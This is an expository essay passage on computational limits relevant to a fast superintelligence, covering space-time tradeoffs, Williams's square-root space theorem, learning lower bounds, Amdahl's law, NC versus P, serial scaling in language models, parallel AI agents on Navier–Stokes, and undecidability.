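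No one knows whether PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, contains any problem outside P, the class solvable in polynomial time. This is close to asking how much unlimited speed would help a machine with limited memory. If P = PSPACE, an ordinary machine with the right program could solve in polynomial time any problem that a very fast machine could solve in polynomial memory. If the classes differ, some of those problems do require the extra speed.

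Nearly everyone in the field expects P and PSPACE to differ, but nobody has proved it. If they were equal, P would also equal NP, because NP (the problems whose "yes" answers a program can check in polynomial time, given the right hint) lies between them. P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, when an Anthropic model produced a computer-checked proof of its algebraic counterpart, Valiant's conjecture, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Proving that a particular problem needs a lot of time is very hard. Majumdar (2026) remarks in *Pushdown Reachability Requires N² Time on Multitape Turing Machines* that researchers have very few such proofs without unproved assumptions, even for problems in PSPACE, and that little has changed since a 1995 survey.

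### Perfect chess in 22 kilobytes

A fast enough computer could use depth-first search to work out, with little memory, whether perfect play on both sides of a chess game leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. The program plays the first legal move in the starting position, then the first legal reply, and so on until the game ends. It records the result, takes back the last move and tries the next one. Once it has tried every move in a position, it passes the best result for the side to move back to the previous position and erases what it stored about the later ones. It only ever stores the current line of play and the best result so far for each position on that line.

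The memory required therefore depends on the length of the longest legal game. Under the international rules, a game ends in a draw once each side has made seventy-five moves with no capture and no pawn move. The sixteen pawns can make at most six moves each, for a total of 96, and the players can capture thirty pieces, everything except the kings. At least eight of those captures must also be pawn moves for all the pawns to get past each other, so a game can contain at most 96 + 30 − 8 = 118 moves that are captures, pawn moves or both. A game can therefore last at most 118 × 75 = 8,850 moves by each side, or 17,700 single moves.

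No chess position allows more than 218 legal moves, so one byte, which has 256 possible values, is enough to record a move. The line of play takes at most 17,700 bytes. A win, draw or loss fits in two bits, so storing the best result so far for each position on the line adds about 4,400 bytes. The program doesn't need to store the positions themselves, because it can rebuild any of them by replaying the game from the start. The total is about 22 kilobytes, plus a little for the program itself. This is less than the 64 kilobytes of memory in the Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982.

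A full search of chess takes an enormous number of steps. In 1950 Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of forty moves a side, and a full search also has to go through games hundreds of times longer. With thirty legal moves at each turn, there would be around 30^17,700 lines of maximum length, or roughly 10^26,000. This is still within the limit from counting states, because twenty-two kilobytes is about 177,000 bits, which have around 10^53,000 possible settings.

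A machine with more memory could do the job in far fewer steps. John Tromp, a computer scientist, has estimated that there are about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions. Leaving aside the rules about repetition and lack of progress, a program with room for a table of all of them could start from the finished positions and work backwards, in perhaps 10⁴⁷ steps. It would need about 10⁴⁵ bits of memory, while the small-memory program needs only 22 kilobytes but takes 10^26,000 steps. No one could build a machine to run either program, but unlimited speed would make the small-memory one possible.

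The method relies on the rule that cuts off long games. In *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n × n Chess Requires Time Exponential in n* (1981), Fraenkel and Lichtenstein considered chess on boards of any size without this rule. A game can then last so long that storing even the current line of play takes more than any polynomial amount of memory.

### Williams's theorem

The chess program saves memory by discarding results and working them out again when it needs them. In 1977 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant published a proof that a version of this works for every program on a multitape Turing machine, which has several tapes, each with its own head. If the program takes *t* steps, another program can get the same answer using about *t* / log *t* memory, where log *t* is the number of times one can halve *t* before reaching 1. The saving is small, but many researchers came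 to believe that nothing much better was possible.

Williams proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025; *Journal of the ACM*, 2026) that about √(*t* log *t*) is enough. Both bounds omit a constant factor that depends on the machine, so the figures below indicate only the scale.

| Steps (*t*) | 1977 bound: *t* / log *t* | Williams: √(*t* log *t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50,000 bits | 4,500 bits |
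| 1 billion | 33 million bits | 170,000 bits |
| 1 trillion | 25 billion bits | 6.3 million bits |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits | 7.7 billion bits |

The table can also be read in reverse, to find what a fixed memory can do with unlimited speed. The 1977 bound implies that a machine with one gigabyte of memory can reproduce any multitape computation of up to about 300 billion steps. Williams's bound raises that limit to about 10¹⁸ steps, even if the original computation filled 10¹⁸ squares of tape.

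The proof first divides the run into blocks of *b* steps and each tape into blocks of *b* squares. Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant had already shown how to rearrange a program, without greatly increasing the number of steps, so that each head stays inside one tape block during each block of steps. Working out what happens in a block of steps then requires only the machine's state at the end of the previous block and the contents of the tape blocks under the heads. Those contents were either on the tape at the start or written during an earlier block of steps.

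These dependencies form a tree when traced backwards from the end of the run. The final block is the root, with branches to the few earlier blocks it depends on, which branch to still earlier ones, back to the starting tapes. The same block appears in many places in the tree, and the method recomputes it every time. The tree can be *t*/*b* levels deep. A depth-first search like the one for chess would store *b* bits for each level, or (*t*/*b*) × *b* = *t* bits in all, so it would save no memory.

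Williams overcame this with an algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz had published the year before in *Tree Evaluation Is in Space O(log n · log log n)*. It uses one working area of about *b* bits for the whole tree and only about log *b* bits for each level. It does this by adding new values to what the memory already holds and subtracting them later.

A small case shows how that can work. Two registers hold numbers *p* and *q*, which other parts of the calculation still need. The program can recompute two further numbers, *x* and *y*, and add them to the registers or subtract them, but has no spare room to store them. To put the product *xy* into a third register, it can add (*p* + *x*)(*q* + *y*), subtract (*p* + *x*)*q*, subtract *p*(*q* + *y*) and add *pq*. Everything cancels except *xy*, and the program can then restore *p* and *q* in their registers. With *p* = 5, *q* = 7, *x* =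 2 and *y* = 3, the sum is 70 − 49 − 50 + 35 = 6. The program has to compute *x* and *y* several times, and in a deep tree these repetitions multiply from level to level. Cook and Mertz use polynomials instead of a single product, but rely on the same kind of cancellation.

The total memory is then about *b* + (*t*/*b*) × log *b*. Larger blocks need a larger working area but make the tree shallower, so the best block length is about √(*t* log *t*). For a trillion steps, each block is 6.3 million steps long and the tree has about 160,000 levels. At 23 bits per level, the tree adds 3.6 million bits to the working area.

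The remaining difficulty is that the shape of the tree depends on where the heads go, which nobody knows before running the program. Williams therefore tries every possible pattern of head movements in turn. A pattern takes very little memory to write down, because between one block of steps and the next, each head either stays in its tape block or moves one block left or right. If the pattern is wrong, some simulated head eventually moves differently from the guess, and the method passes a failure signal up to the root and tries the next pattern.

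### What the theorem leaves out

Williams's simulation saves memory but takes far more time. Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan (2026), in *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors*, put its running time at 2 to the power of a constant times √(*t* log *t*). If the constant is 1, simulating a trillion-step program takes a number of steps with almost two million digits. Nobody would do this on a real computer, but with unlimited speed the extra steps would not matter, which makes the theorem unusually relevant here.

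It also covers only multitape machines, whose heads move one square at a time. An ordinary computer can jump to any address in a single step, so a block of steps can read from places that many earlier blocks wrote to. The record of these dependencies then becomes too large to store. Williams's method still works, with slightly more memory, if the pattern of jumps is easy to calculate in advance. He did not know how to extend it to computers in general.

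OpenAI released a partial answer in September 2026. According to Henzinger and colleagues, its manuscript shows how to simulate *t* steps of a one-tape machine in about *t*^(2/5) memory, improving on the √*t* bound from 1968. A one-tape machine can imitate *t* steps of an ordinary computer in roughly *t*² steps, so about (*t*²)^(2/5) = *t*^(4/5) memory is enough to simulate the ordinary computer. For a trillion steps this is 4 billion bits, before logarithmic factors, compared with 6.3 million for a multitape machine. In *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*, Williams (2026) announced further extensions beyond multitape machines, from joint work with Danil Sibgatullin that had not yet appeared.

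Circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates, turned out to be easier. Shalunov (2026) reduced them directly to tree evaluation and showed that about √(*s* log *s*) memory is enough to evaluate a circuit of *s* gates. For multitape machines, Henzinger and colleagues removed the logarithm from Williams's bound, reducing it to √*t*, but only if the machine can also use a very large memory that already holds other data and must be returned unchanged.

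Randomised calculations raise a different problem, because a program that recomputes part of one has to use the same coin tosses every time. The obvious solution is to store them all. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)*, found a way to use somewhat less memory, building on counting algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted the month before. For a trillion steps, *t*/√(log *t*) is about 160 billion bits, a saving of only about a factor of six. Ben Daniel also shows that this kind of exact counting cannot bring the exponent of *t* below 1 unless a further standard assumption about hard problems is false.

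Williams's theorem implies that speed is useful to a machine with fixed memory, because some problems solvable in *n* bits take a multitape machine more than *n*^1.9 steps. If the machine could solve all of them within *n*^1.9 steps, then by the theorem each would need only about *n*^0.95 bits, up to a logarithmic factor. But an older result, the space hierarchy theorem, shows that some of them need more memory than that. The same argument works for any exponent below 2. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that researchers had expected a result like this to be true but had no idea how to prove it.

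Proving P ≠ PSPACE requires much more: a problem in PSPACE that can't be solved in time bounded by any fixed power of *n*. *You Need Much Less Memory than Time*, in Communications of the ACM, points out that this would follow if someone could show that *t* steps of computation can be done with memory below every fixed power of *t*, such as *t*^0.1 or *t*^0.01. Such a result is a long way off. Majumdar cites a lower bound just short of *n*² for one PSPACE-complete problem, meaning one to which every other problem in PSPACE reduces. The time required may well be exponential, in which case unlimited speed would help far more than anyone can currently prove.

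### Knowledge that has to be stored

All these methods save memory by recomputing what they erase. The chess program can erase the value of a position because the rules determine it, and Williams's simulation can erase a tape block because it can recompute the block from the input, which it keeps. Some facts do not follow from anything else the machine has, so it cannot recover them after erasing them, however fast it runs.

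Suppose, for example, that a telephone directory lists a million people with ten-digit numbers, all chosen at random. Each number contains about 33 bits of information, so the whole list contains about 33 million bits, or 4 megabytes. A machine with one megabyte of memory has 8 million bits and can produce at most 2^8,000,000 of the roughly 2^33,000,000 possible directories, one for each setting of its memory. Whatever its program and however fast it runs, its chance of being able to reproduce the right directory is therefore at most about 1 in 2^25,000,000.

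Most real knowledge is less random than that, so speed does help. A table of logarithms takes up a whole book, but a program of a few lines can recreate it. A very fast machine could also search for shorter descriptions of what it has stored by running every short program that fits in its memory and keeping one that reproduces the data. But it can't compress the data below the length of the shortest such program, and for a large collection of facts about the world that length is probably large. Nobody knows how large it would be for everything a superintelligence would need to know.

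The language model from the last section, with its 500 billion parameters, is an in-between case. The parameters are the result of a calculation, so a fast enough machine could delete them and repeat the training whenever someone asked a question. It would have to keep the training text instead, which may well take up more memory than the parameters. The text records what many people saw and decided, which the machine cannot derive from scratch.

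Chess requires storing almost nothing of this kind. Its rules fit on a few pages and determine everything else, so 22 kilobytes are enough. A doctor's knowledge of which drugs cause which side effects is much more like the directory.

### Learning from evidence that goes by once

A machine could try to get round this by learning the facts as they arrive and keeping only a summary. How well that works depends on the problem. A program estimating how often a coin lands heads needs two running totals and can forget the individual tosses. In *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (2016), the computer scientist Ran Raz proved that no such summary exists for some problems.

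Raz's problem, called parity learning, is to learn a secret string of *n* bits from a stream of samples. Each sample consists of a random string of *n* bits and one answer bit. The answer bit is the parity of the number of positions where both strings have a 1, meaning it is 0 if that number is even and 1 if it is odd.

Suppose the secret is 101. The sample 110 shares one 1 with it, in the first position, so its answer is 1. The sample 011 also gets the answer 1, and 111 gets 0. The learner can recover the secret from these three samples. The samples 110 and 111 differ only in the last position and have different answers, so the last bit of the secret must be 1. Since 011 gets the answer 1, the middle bit must then be 0, and since 110 gets the answer 1, the first bit must be 1.

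The same elimination works for a secret of 1,000 bits. Slightly more than 1,000 samples are enough, but the learner has to store about 1,000 equations of 1,000 bits each, or up to a million bits. A learner with little memory could instead store a single guess at the secret and check it against new samples, moving to the next guess as soon as an answer disagrees. This takes only a little more than 1,000 bits of memory, but the learner could go through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ guesses, each using at least one new sample.

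Raz proved that no method in between is much better. Any learner with less than *n*²/25 bits of memory needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with *n*. For *n* = 1,000, the threshold is 40,000 bits, or about 5 kilobytes. The proof doesn't limit how much the learner computes between samples, so the result applies even to a machine of unlimited speed. Such a machine can run any computation on the samples it still holds, but it can't recover those it has discarded or make new ones arrive faster.

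The difficulty disappears if the machine can reread the samples, for example in a book that lists 1,000 or so of them. Known methods can solve equations like these with working memory that grows only as the square of log *n*, which for *n* = 1,000 is about a hundred bits before constant factors. These methods recompute a great deal, but that doesn't matter if speed is unlimited. A fast machine with a small working memory could therefore do very well with written records that it can reread, but badly at learning from events that it sees only once.

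Parity is an extreme case, because a learner with only part of the evidence can hardly guess better than chance. Many everyday patterns can be learned well enough from rough summaries. But *Extractor-Based Time-Space Lower Bounds for Learning* (Garg, Raz and Tal, 2018) extended Raz's result to a broad class of learning problems, including some in which the secret is a short logical formula. Nobody has shown where the learning that matters for superintelligence, such as working out a scientific theory from observations, falls between the coin and parity examples.

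## Speed and parallel capacity

One fast processor can do the work of many slow ones by switching between their calculations. Suppose a thousand clerks each work on a different calculation at one step per second. A single clerk working a thousand times faster can do one step of every calculation each second. This clerk still needs all thousand notepads, because each calculation has reached a different point. Similarly, if each calculation needs a gigabyte of memory, the fast processor needs a terabyte to run all thousand.

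Serial speed can replace parallel capacity, though this usually takes more memory. Parallel capacity can replace serial speed only on some tasks. If every step needs the result of the step before, a thousand slow clerks are no quicker than one, because 999 of them are waiting at any moment.

### Total work and critical path

The total work of a calculation is the number of steps in it. Its critical path is the longest chain of steps in which each step can't start until the one before it finishes. A single processor takes as long as it needs to run every step in turn. Adding processors can shorten that time, but not below the time it takes to run the critical path.

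One processor needs seven additions in a row to sum 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6. Four processors can add neighbouring pairs simultaneously to get 4, 5, 14 and 8, then two of them get 9 and 22, and one gets 31. The total work is still seven additions, but the critical path is only three. The futures researcher Sandberg points out in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that, in general, adding *N* numbers takes *N* − 1 additions on one processor and about log *N* rounds on *N* processors. For a million numbers, that means 999,999 additions in a row or 20 rounds.

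Sandberg's contrasting example is the three-body problem, which asks how three bodies move under one another's gravity. A program that simulates them must calculate their current positions before it can calculate their next ones. Cryptographers have deliberately designed problems whose steps must be done in order. In 1999 Ron Rivest published a puzzle that requires squaring a number about 80 trillion times in succession, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number of more than 600 digits. Rivest expected it to take 35 years to solve. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019, after running an ordinary desktop machine for about three and a half years. Using a thousand such machines would have sped this up very little.

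Rivest had a shortcut, though, because anyone who knows the prime factors of the 600-digit number can skip almost all the squarings. The critical path depends on the method, and a different method for the same problem may have a much shorter one. For example, *n* processors can work out *n* running totals, such as the daily balances on a bank statement, in about log *n* rounds, even though each total seems to depend on the one before. *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026) uses this standard result. In the first round, each processor adds to its own number the number one place to its left, in the second the number two places to its left, and in the third the number four places to its left. For the eight numbers above, this gives 3, 4, 8, 9, 14, 23, 25 and 31 after three rounds.

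### Amdahl's law

Most jobs combine steps that must happen in order with work that can be divided among processors. Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours, of which 10 are sequential and 90 can be divided perfectly. With *n* processors, the job takes 10 + 90/*n* hours. Ten processors finish in 19 hours, which is 5.3 times as fast as one. Ten thousand finish in 10 hours and 32 seconds, and no number of processors can finish in less than 10 hours.

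If *s* is the share of the work that has to run in order, the speed-up from *n* processors is 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*), which cannot exceed 1/*s*. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967.

| Share that runs in order | 10 processors | 100 processors | 10,000 processors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 9.99 times | 10 times |
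| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 99 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 9.9 times | 91 times | 909 times | 1,000 times |

A single processor that runs 10,000 times faster shortens both parts of the job, so it finishes the 100 hours of work in 36 seconds.

John Gustafson argued in 1988 that Amdahl's law makes parallel machines look worse than they are, because people who get more processors usually take on bigger problems. If the divisible part grows and the serial part stays at 10 hours, the serial share shrinks and the speed-up keeps rising. This is a fair defence of parallel machines in general, but it doesn't help someone who wants a particular answer sooner.

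### The classes NC and P

Amdahl's law takes the serial share as given. Complexity theorists instead ask which problems have a short critical path under the best possible method. P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in a polynomial number of steps. It contains NC ("Nick's class", after Nick Pippenger), the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in a number of rounds that is at most a fixed power of log *n*, where *n* is the size of the input. For a million items, log *n* is about 20, so its square is about 400 rounds and its cube about 8,000, whereas one processor needs a million steps just to read the input.

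Some problems in P seem to resist this kind of speed-up. In the circuit value problem, the task is to determine whether the last gate in a network of logic gates outputs 1, given the network's inputs. Processors can evaluate a whole layer at once when the network is wide and shallow. In a long, narrow network, though, each gate needs the previous gate's output, and nobody knows a general way to avoid evaluating them in order.

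The circuit value problem is P-complete, meaning it is in P and every other problem in P translates into it by a procedure that is itself easy to run in parallel. If any P-complete problem had a fast parallel method, every problem in P would have one, and NC would equal P.

In *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Graph Degeneracy and k-Core Decomposition*, Blin, Couto and colleagues (2026) study a more everyday P-complete problem. Everyone with fewer than three friends in a social network is removed, then everyone left with fewer than three, and so on until nobody else has to go. Each removal can trigger another, but an approximate answer doesn't require following the whole sequence. Richard Anderson and Ernst Mayr showed in the 1980s that a fast parallel method can estimate how tightly connected the most tightly connected group is, to within slightly more than a factor of two.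 A fast parallel method that gets closer than a factor of two would imply NC = P.

Nearly everyone in the field expects NC and P to differ, but nobody had proved it by early December 2026. Blin and colleagues report that even a much weaker question is open, both for P as a whole and for the circuit value problem. The question is whether a polynomial number of processors can always cut the running time by at least some small power of *n*. Such a gain is always possible with exponentially many processors.

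The status of these questions could change quickly. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. Several were old problems about computation, but Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) noted that none of the solutions brought P versus NP any closer. In late November, Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) said a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". A week later, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow did not expect to live to see one. P versus NC is a separate problem, but it also requires a proof that every efficient method of a certain kind fails.

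Such proofs are still weak. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, a proof from November shows that checking a list of *n* items for duplicates takes at least *n*(log *n*)ᵃ gates, for some positive constant *a*. Earlier bounds for general circuits on comparable problems grew only in proportion to *n*. To separate NC from P, someone would have to find a problem in P that no shallow circuit can solve with any polynomial number of gates, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰⁰.

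Problems in NC are unusually well suited to a machine with unlimited speed and little memory, because the machine doesn't need separate memory for each parallel processor it replaces. It can evaluate a shallow circuit by depth-first search, as in the chess program of the last section, storing a few bits for each layer and recomputing a gate whenever it needs the value. A circuit with 400 layers would take perhaps a thousand bits beyond the input, although the number of steps could approach 2⁴⁰⁰. Methods for solving parity equations in very little memory use the same idea.

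### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Machine-learning researchers usually report the computation behind a model as one total, without separating steps that run in parallel from steps that run in sequence. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that the distinction matters, using Sudoku as an example. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others. Adding solvers therefore speeds up a pile of easy puzzles but not a single hard one, even when both take the same total number of steps.

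"The Serial Scaling Hypothesis" proposes that for many important machine-learning problems, more parallel computation will not be enough and progress requires more steps in sequence. It calls a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC (the same class as NC), the class of problems that can be solved by shallow circuits with majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1. A problem can meet this definition and still run much faster on parallel machines. For example, it would count as inherently serial if parallel machines could cut *n* steps to √*n* rounds and no further, which is a thousandfold gain when *n* is 1 million.

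Liu and colleagues propose that cellular automata, many-body mechanics, sequential decision problems and mathematical question answering are all inherently serial. The case is strongest for cellular automata. In Rule 110, for example, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and eight rules determine its next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a cell's value many steps later is P-complete. For mechanics, they rely on a 1982 construction by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, in which colliding billiard balls act as logic gates. A parallel method that could always predict the balls' motion quickly could also evaluate circuits quickly.

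All of this assumes that NC and P differ. On that assumption, Liu and colleagues prove that in some specially constructed decision problems, even an approximately optimal choice requires inherently serial computation. They also prove a theorem about diffusion models, which generate an image or a text by removing noise over many steps. If the network that runs at each step has constant depth, the whole model can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve, even with infinitely many steps. The theorem requires that the network be well trained and that the output's size not grow with the problem. According to a later paper, *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026), a closely related kind of generator can gain serial depth when each step also receives the previous step's estimate of the answer.

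For language models, theorems by other researchers show that a single pass through a fixed number of layers, with limited numerical precision, can compute only what constant-depth circuits can. The claim that mathematical questions need more than this is a conjecture. Liu and colleagues point out that a school word problem works like a network of quantities, each calculated from earlier ones, and that evaluating such networks is P-complete in general. But P-completeness describes how difficulty grows with problem size, so a school problem with eight dependent steps may still fit easily within a model's layers. Liu and colleagues accept that most practical cases of a serial problem could turn out to be parallel, and that a parallel approximation is sometimes good enough.

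In one of the experiments they cite, a simulated humanoid learned to move better with a network of 8 layers, each 256 units wide, than with one of 4 layers, each 4,096 units wide. In others, language models did better on mathematics with one long chain of reasoning than with a vote among several shorter chains of the same total length. These results fit the hypothesis, though the humanoid's deeper network may simply have been easier to train.

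### Why writing out steps adds depth

A transformer, the usual design for language models, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a fixed number of layers. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model with 96 layers. Reading a text of 32,768 tokens takes 96 sequential steps, because each layer handles all the tokens at once. Writing a text of that length takes 96 × 32,768 = 3,145,728 sequential steps, because each new token depends on the tokens before it and requires another pass through all the layers.

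Within one pass, a result from layer 96 cannot go back to layer 1. Once the model writes the result down, the next pass can use it from layer 1 onward. To produce row 1,000 of a cellular automaton in a single pass, the model would have to compute a thousand rows, each dependent on the one before, in 96 layers. If it can write out each row in turn, each pass only has to apply the eight rules to the previous row. Researchers call this chain of thought. The model's parameters stay the same, but the length of the calculation can grow with the problem.

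Unlimited speed would be useful to an existing model. Nobody today waits for a trillion tokens of reasoning before an answer, but a fast enough machine could write them in a second. It would need memory for the text, although it could erase parts it no longer needed.

Unlimited speed would also change which network designs make sense. Older recurrent networks read one token at a time and use the result when reading the next, so a recurrent network with 96 layers takes 96*n* sequential steps to read *n* tokens. Engineers preferred transformers largely because they could train them on parallel hardware. That advantage would disappear on a machine with unlimited serial speed and no extra parallel capacity.

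### One fast researcher or ten thousand

Suppose a laboratory can have either one researcher who works 10,000 times faster than normal or 10,000 equally able researchers who work at normal speed. Either option supplies 10,000 researcher-years per calendar year. The fast researcher is a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, while the 10,000 form a large research organisation.

A project that would take one ordinary person ten years takes a researcher who works 10,000 times faster 8.8 hours. If every step depends on the last, 10,000 ordinary researchers still need the full ten years. If a tenth of the work has to happen in order and the rest divides perfectly, they need a year and eight hours. Both options take a year only when the work consists of 10,000 separate one-year projects. Even then, the fast researcher finishes the first project in 53 minutes and can use what they learned from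 it in the other 9,999.

These figures overstate the team's capacity because they leave out coordination, whereas the fast researcher only has to read their own notes. Ten thousand people form almost 50 million pairs, far too many for everyone to talk to everyone. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) compares human groups to circuits, whose gates pass results on to other gates. If each leader combines the reports of ten people, combining the results from 10,000 people takes four layers of leaders, and every layer takes time and loses detail.

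People who work separately also duplicate each other's work. If a problem has 10,000 plausible approaches and 10,000 researchers each pick one at random, about 3,700 approaches go untried. Economists often account for this duplication in growth models by assuming diminishing returns to additional researchers. The fast researcher can avoid it by keeping a list and trying all 10,000 approaches in turn.

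This arithmetic leaves out some of the team's advantages. Ten thousand different people have different training and make different mistakes, so one of them may immediately see something the fast researcher overlooks for all 10,000 years. Together they can also remember more than one person can. Much of this advantage disappears if the team consists of copies of one person, because the copies start with the same blind spots and tend to have the same first idea.

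Copies also need storage. On Bostrom's upper estimate of 10¹⁵ bits for a brain, the fast researcher takes up 125 terabytes and 10,000 separate copies take up 1.25 million terabytes. A machine that gained only speed couldn't store the copies unless it already had enough storage. Copies of a language model need much less, because they can all share the same parameters. The 500-billion-parameter model discussed earlier takes up about a terabyte, and 10,000 transcripts of a megabyte each would add one per cent to that. A fast machine could recompute everything else about a copy from its transcript whenever it switched to that copy.

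Laboratories could also employ many fast minds at once, but then distance matters more. As Sandberg points out, signals already travel close to the speed of light, so communication can't speed up along with thought. A message to the far side of the Earth and back takes at least 0.13 seconds, which is 22 minutes to someone who thinks 10,000 times faster than normal.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

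In September 2026 OpenAI tried something close to the 10,000-researcher option. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, all copies of one language model working in parallel, proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in a form a computer could check.

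Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make about 100 agent-years, though the true figure is probably somewhat lower because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent one another 2.7 million messages. Each agent averaged 13 million tokens and a message every twenty minutes, so they worked as a team in frequent contact rather than making 10,000 separate attempts.

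OpenAI assigned the groups to different versions of the problem. Some tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others looked for a counterexample. A single researcher would have had to work on these one at a time and guess which to try first.

The work also proceeded in stages. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the simpler Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and showed that flows governed by them can break down even with no outside force. OpenAI's researchers gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. They later pooled the most useful findings from the different groups and shared them with the agents, including the group that found the proof. They also switched to a better-trained version of the model during the run, so the result did not come from the number of agents alone.

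Much of the work behind the result came before the run. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who by 2023 had proved that the Euler equations break down under a less well-behaved force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge worked with several AI models on related problems for about a year, and by 22 August they had a checked proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force. OpenAI credits the pair with proving this first, but the two sides disagree about whether the pair's use of the company's products helped OpenAI's models.

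The run lasted 88 hours, so no chain of dependent steps in it took longer than that. If it had room for all the transcripts, one agent running 10,000 times faster could have done the same work in 88 hours by playing each part in turn, and one running a million times faster could have done it in 53 minutes. Adding more agents at normal speed could have shortened the run only to the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. Nobody has reported how long that chain was, or how many of the 130 billion tokens the final proof needed.

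Fortnow doubts that running many language models at once would be enough to solve P versus NP. In a post on the blog Computational Complexity, he compares this approach to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon, because there is too much to do on the way. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research within months, so Fortnow would have to be sure that humans could not solve the problem in hundreds of years. The reader did not see what could justify that confidence. The reply is convincing if the centuries of research happen in sequence, as they would for a fast mind. A hundred agent-years of work done in parallel over 88 hours leaves much less time for one discovery to lead to the next.

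## Undecidable problems, infinite speed and physical limits

Every calculation described so far would finish if the machine had enough speed and memory. Even a full search of chess would end after something like 10^26,000 steps. Some questions about programs are harder, because no single method answers them correctly in every case, however many steps it takes. Several writers have argued that such questions limit how intelligent any machine could become.

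### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten and then stops obviously halts, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number obviously doesn't. Other cases are less clear. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can test each of these even numbers in turn by trying every pair of smaller primes, and stop at the first one that no pair adds up to. This program halts only if the conjecture is false, so knowing whether it halts would settle the conjecture.

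The halting problem is to determine whether a program eventually stops, for any program and any input. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Suppose there were such a program, called Halts, which takes the text of a program and an input, always finishes, and always answers correctly. We could then use Halts to write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program and runs Halts to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.

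Suppose someone runs Contrary on its own text. If Contrary stops, Halts must have returned "no", meaning that Contrary would run for ever. If Contrary runs for ever, Halts must have returned "yes", meaning that Contrary would stop. Halts is wrong in both cases, so a program like Halts can't exist.

The proof doesn't depend on how long Halts takes, so a faster computer doesn't help. If a program halts, running it on a very fast machine will eventually show that it does. But a program that is still running after 10¹⁰⁰ steps might halt on the next step or never.

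### Rice's theorem and Gödel's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that almost every general question about what programs do is undecidable too. If a property depends only on which output a program gives for each input, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has that property.

For example, suppose a checker could tell whether any program ever prints the number 7. To find out whether a program T halts, one could write a new program that runs T without printing anything and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 only if T halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to facts about a program's text, such as its length, or to what a program does in its first thousand steps, which anyone can find out by running it.

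Kurt Gödel had found a similar limit on proof in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough that a computer can check any proof. According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has some statement of arithmetic that can be neither proved nor disproved within it.

Turing's result shows why. Suppose a system proved only true statements, and proved for every program either that it halts or that it never does. A computer could then solve the halting problem by listing all the proofs, shortest first, until it found one that settled whether a given program halts. Some programs must therefore run forever without the system being able to prove it. This argument assumes that everything the system proves is true, which is a stronger assumption than consistency, but Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency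 is enough. A fast enough computer could find any proof that exists and fits in its memory, but more speed would not help with these programs, because the system has no proof that they never halt.

### Busy beavers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó turned the halting problem into a competition. Contestants look for the *n*-state Turing machine that takes the most steps before halting. Each machine starts on a tape of 0s and can write only 0s and 1s. S(*n*) is the number of steps the winning machine takes.

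Anyone who knew S(*n*) could tell whether an *n*-state machine halts by running it for S(*n*) steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop. So no program can compute S(*n*) for every *n*. It also outgrows every function that a program can compute, because a computable function that stayed above S(*n*) could be used as the time limit instead.

| States | S(*n*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
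| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 |

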